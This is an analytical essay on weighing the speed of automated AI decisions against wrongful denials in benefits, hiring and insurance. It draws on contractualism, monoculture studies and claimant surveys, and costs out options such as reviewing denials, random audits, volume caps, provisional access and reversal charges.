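Each day, the example agency immediately approves 8,550 eligible people and wrongly denies 450. If an immediate answer is worth $25 to each person approved, they gain $213,750 in total. Unreviewed denials cost $185,400, so on these figures the quick system does more good than harm.

But the agency can approve the 8,550 at once and check only the denials, so it doesn't need to choose between the two groups. Their interests conflict only when everyone waits for the same staff, so that a longer check for one person delays the next.

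The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a reason not to add up small gains. Under this theory, an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, and people's objections are compared one by one. One person's loss of $412 therefore outweighs another's loss of $25, however many people lose $25. But nearly every public service imposes a small risk of serious harm on someone for the convenience of many, and few people would want to abolish them all.

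One answer is to compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be wrongly denied. If each eligible applicant has a 5% chance of a wrongful denial, the expected loss is $20.60, and everyone would accept that risk in return for a $25 gain. This works only if the risk is roughly equal. Suppose 500 applicants with irregular earnings receive 250 of the 450 wrongful denials. Their expected loss is $206 each, while everyone else's is under $10. The 500 have good reason to reject the arrangement, but the unequal risk would not show up in the average error rate, which is still 5%.

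### Errors that fall on the same people

Repeated errors also take away the usual remedy of reapplying. If the agency's errors were independent, only about 22 of the 450 people wrongly denied today would be wrongly denied a second time. If the same system makes the same mistake about the same file, all 450 will be denied again.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this pattern in about 4 million job applications. All went through one company, pymetrics, which scored people on online games for 156 employers. Its models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers seldom looked further at those. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. An applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least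 one positive recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large companies, the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

The study doesn't show that the repeated rejections were mistakes. But in its simulation, every applicant received a positive recommendation from at least one model, so no applicant was unsuitable for everything.

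Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing an algorithm doesn't leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people won't get a job, whatever method employers use. The candidate the first firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice. They add that bias is easier to find in one ranking than in 90.

That defence works only if the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, people would have a better chance with varied algorithms, though they think this is because of an unstated increase in the number of jobs. Benefits, medical cover and accounts do go to everyone who qualifies. A wrongful denial doesn't free a place for somebody else, so only the payer gains from what the 450 people lost. An operator should therefore record how often the same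 person is denied, and give a second application to a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

### Losses that can't be undone

Powell's reasoning about back pay suggests that operators can tolerate more errors when they can correct them. This is sound as long as D includes the harm people suffer before the correction. A late payment may cost one household $20 in interest and cause another to lose its home. If losing the home counts as a $10,000 loss, the threshold for denying that household rises from 80% to 99%.

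An operator can't know every applicant's circumstances, and if it asks, some will exaggerate. It can instead reduce the loss from a wrong decision, for example by making an emergency payment while it checks. Correcting mistakes quickly also helps, because some losses that can be reversed after two days can't be reversed after six months.

Wrongful approvals can be irreversible as well. A health insurer can't take back an operation, and an AI company can't withdraw instructions that helped someone make a weapon. If a wrongful denial costs a biologist $100 and a wrongful approval has an expected cost of $1 million, the rule is to refuse anyone with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing that harm. Figures like these could make Anthropic's very wide safety margin in biology reasonable. But the $1 million is a guess about a rare disaster, and a company that makes the guess alone can use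 it to justify almost any number of wrongful blocks. The company should publish the assumption and revise it as its classifiers improve.

### Whether affected people should have a say

People who have never needed a benefit may misjudge what a delay or a wrongful denial is like. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested this with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a public servant and an AI that was faster but wrongly rejected more applicants.

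An earlier version of the study, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), gives results for 2,449 of them. On average, the American sample would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get an answer one week sooner, and the British sample would accept 5 points. Taken literally, this means a wrongful rejection was as bad as waiting about 42 weeks for the American sample and 20 weeks for the British one. If a week's wait costs $10, D is about $417 for the American sample, which is close to the example agency's $412 only by coincidence.

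Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale in both the United States and Britain. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where accurate guesses earned money. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. Telling people that they could appeal to a person made no detectable difference to their choices.

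The gaps are small, and these were online participants judging imaginary systems. Claimants don't bear the full cost of wrongful approvals, so they have an interest in a generous rule. But taxpayers and the agency already influence the decision through elections and the agency's budget. Asking claimants how harmful denials and delays are would improve the estimate of D without giving them control over A. A survey of the general public would mostly reach people who will never be subject to these decisions, since about four in five people in the American sample weren't claimants.

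### What the practical options cost in speed

| Option | Who waits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve automatically, review denials | People the AI would deny | Reviewers' time, plus unread wrongful approvals |
| Audit a random sample afterwards | Nobody | Reviewers' time, and most errors stand |
| Cap volume at review capacity | Everyone above the cap | Long queues, or more approvals |
| Keep access during an appeal | Everyone in the appeals queue | Payments to ineligible people |
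| Charge the operator for each reversal | Nobody directly | Resistance to appeals |

**Automatic approval with review of denials** is the fastest option that still protects eligible people, and several American states already require a clinician to make medical refusals. At the agency, 8,650 people a day get an immediate answer and 1,350 wait, but 100 ineligible people are approved without review. Ten-minute checks of every approval would catch about 81 of them, saving $8,100 at a cost of $86,500 in reviewers' time. If people learned what the software approves and wrongful approvals rose tenfold, about one approval in ten would be wrong, and a short check of each would pay for itself. Checking a few approvals at random would give early warning of such a rise.

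The agency also needs a rule for denials that nobody has time to read. If its six reviewers together read 180 denials a day at 10 minutes each and the other 1,170 stand, total daily losses are about $167,000. If those 1,170 become approvals instead, losses are about $84,000. But if each wrongful approval costs $1,000, losses are lower when the unread denials stand, so the agency should let them stand.

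**Random audits** don't slow decisions down if they take place afterward. Fifty careful audits a day would occupy about three reviewers and catch only 16 of the 450 wrongful denials, so audits are mainly useful for measuring errors. After 20 working days, the agency would know its error rate to within about 3 percentage points, and it could see whether errors cluster at certain scores or among certain people. It can also use audits to judge when to stop reviewing, as long as seeded errors show that the auditors are reliable.

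A cap on volume gives reviewers enough time for each file, because V × L never exceeds C. But six reviewers can carefully check only 96 denials a day. If the agency limited applications to keep denials at that number, it could take only about 710 applications a day and would leave more than 9,000 people waiting. Capping only denials would be far kinder to applicants. The agency would deny only people whose files it had checked and approve the other 1,254 it would have denied, at a cost of about $83,600 a day in wrongful approvals.

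Naito designed his cap for patent offices, journals and similar bodies, where AI lets people submit far more than before. Hiring alone gives them little relief, because if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up for only 2.6 years. He would protect people in the queue by fixing the legal date of each submission when it arrives and prioritizing urgent types of case. He acknowledges that waiting is hardest on people with the fewest resources, and that a limit on each person's submissions would be much harder to justify for courts, where access is a right. The same is true of benefits, where individual applicants aren't submitting large numbers of claims.

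**Provisional access during an appeal** gives wrongly denied people their money at once, but it also gives ineligible people a reason to appeal. If everyone the agency denied appealed, and each ineligible person received $100 before losing, the agency would pay ineligible people $90,000 a day and spend another $135,000 handling 1,350 appeals. The total of $225,000 is more than the $180,000 that wrongly denied people now lose. If only a fifth of the ineligible people appealed, the total would be about $81,000. Nobody can be sure beforehand which figure is closer, although Powell expected most people to use the option. Provisional access makes most sense for people who are losing a benefit they already live on, where D is high and the number of cases is limited. Faster appeals reduce the cost, but appeals slow down when many people file them.

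Charging the agency for each reversed decision doesn't delay anyone, and it changes the agency's threshold for denying people. If 12% of wrongly denied people still appealed, a $500 charge per reversal would raise the agency's average loss from each wrongful denial from $12 to $72. The agency would then deny only people with at least a 42% chance of being ineligible, up from 11%. Reaching the 80% threshold would take a charge of about $3,300, which would make the agency bear the full loss.

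A charge this large gives the operator a strong reason to fight or discourage appeals, so an independent body should decide them. The charge also has less effect on a public agency, since taxpayers pay it and may also receive it, unless it comes out of the budget of the department that made the mistake. The charge could be based on random audits instead of appeals. If outside auditors estimated that a third of the agency's denials were wrong, the agency would owe $400 for each of the 450 people wrongly denied each day, whether or not any of them had complained.
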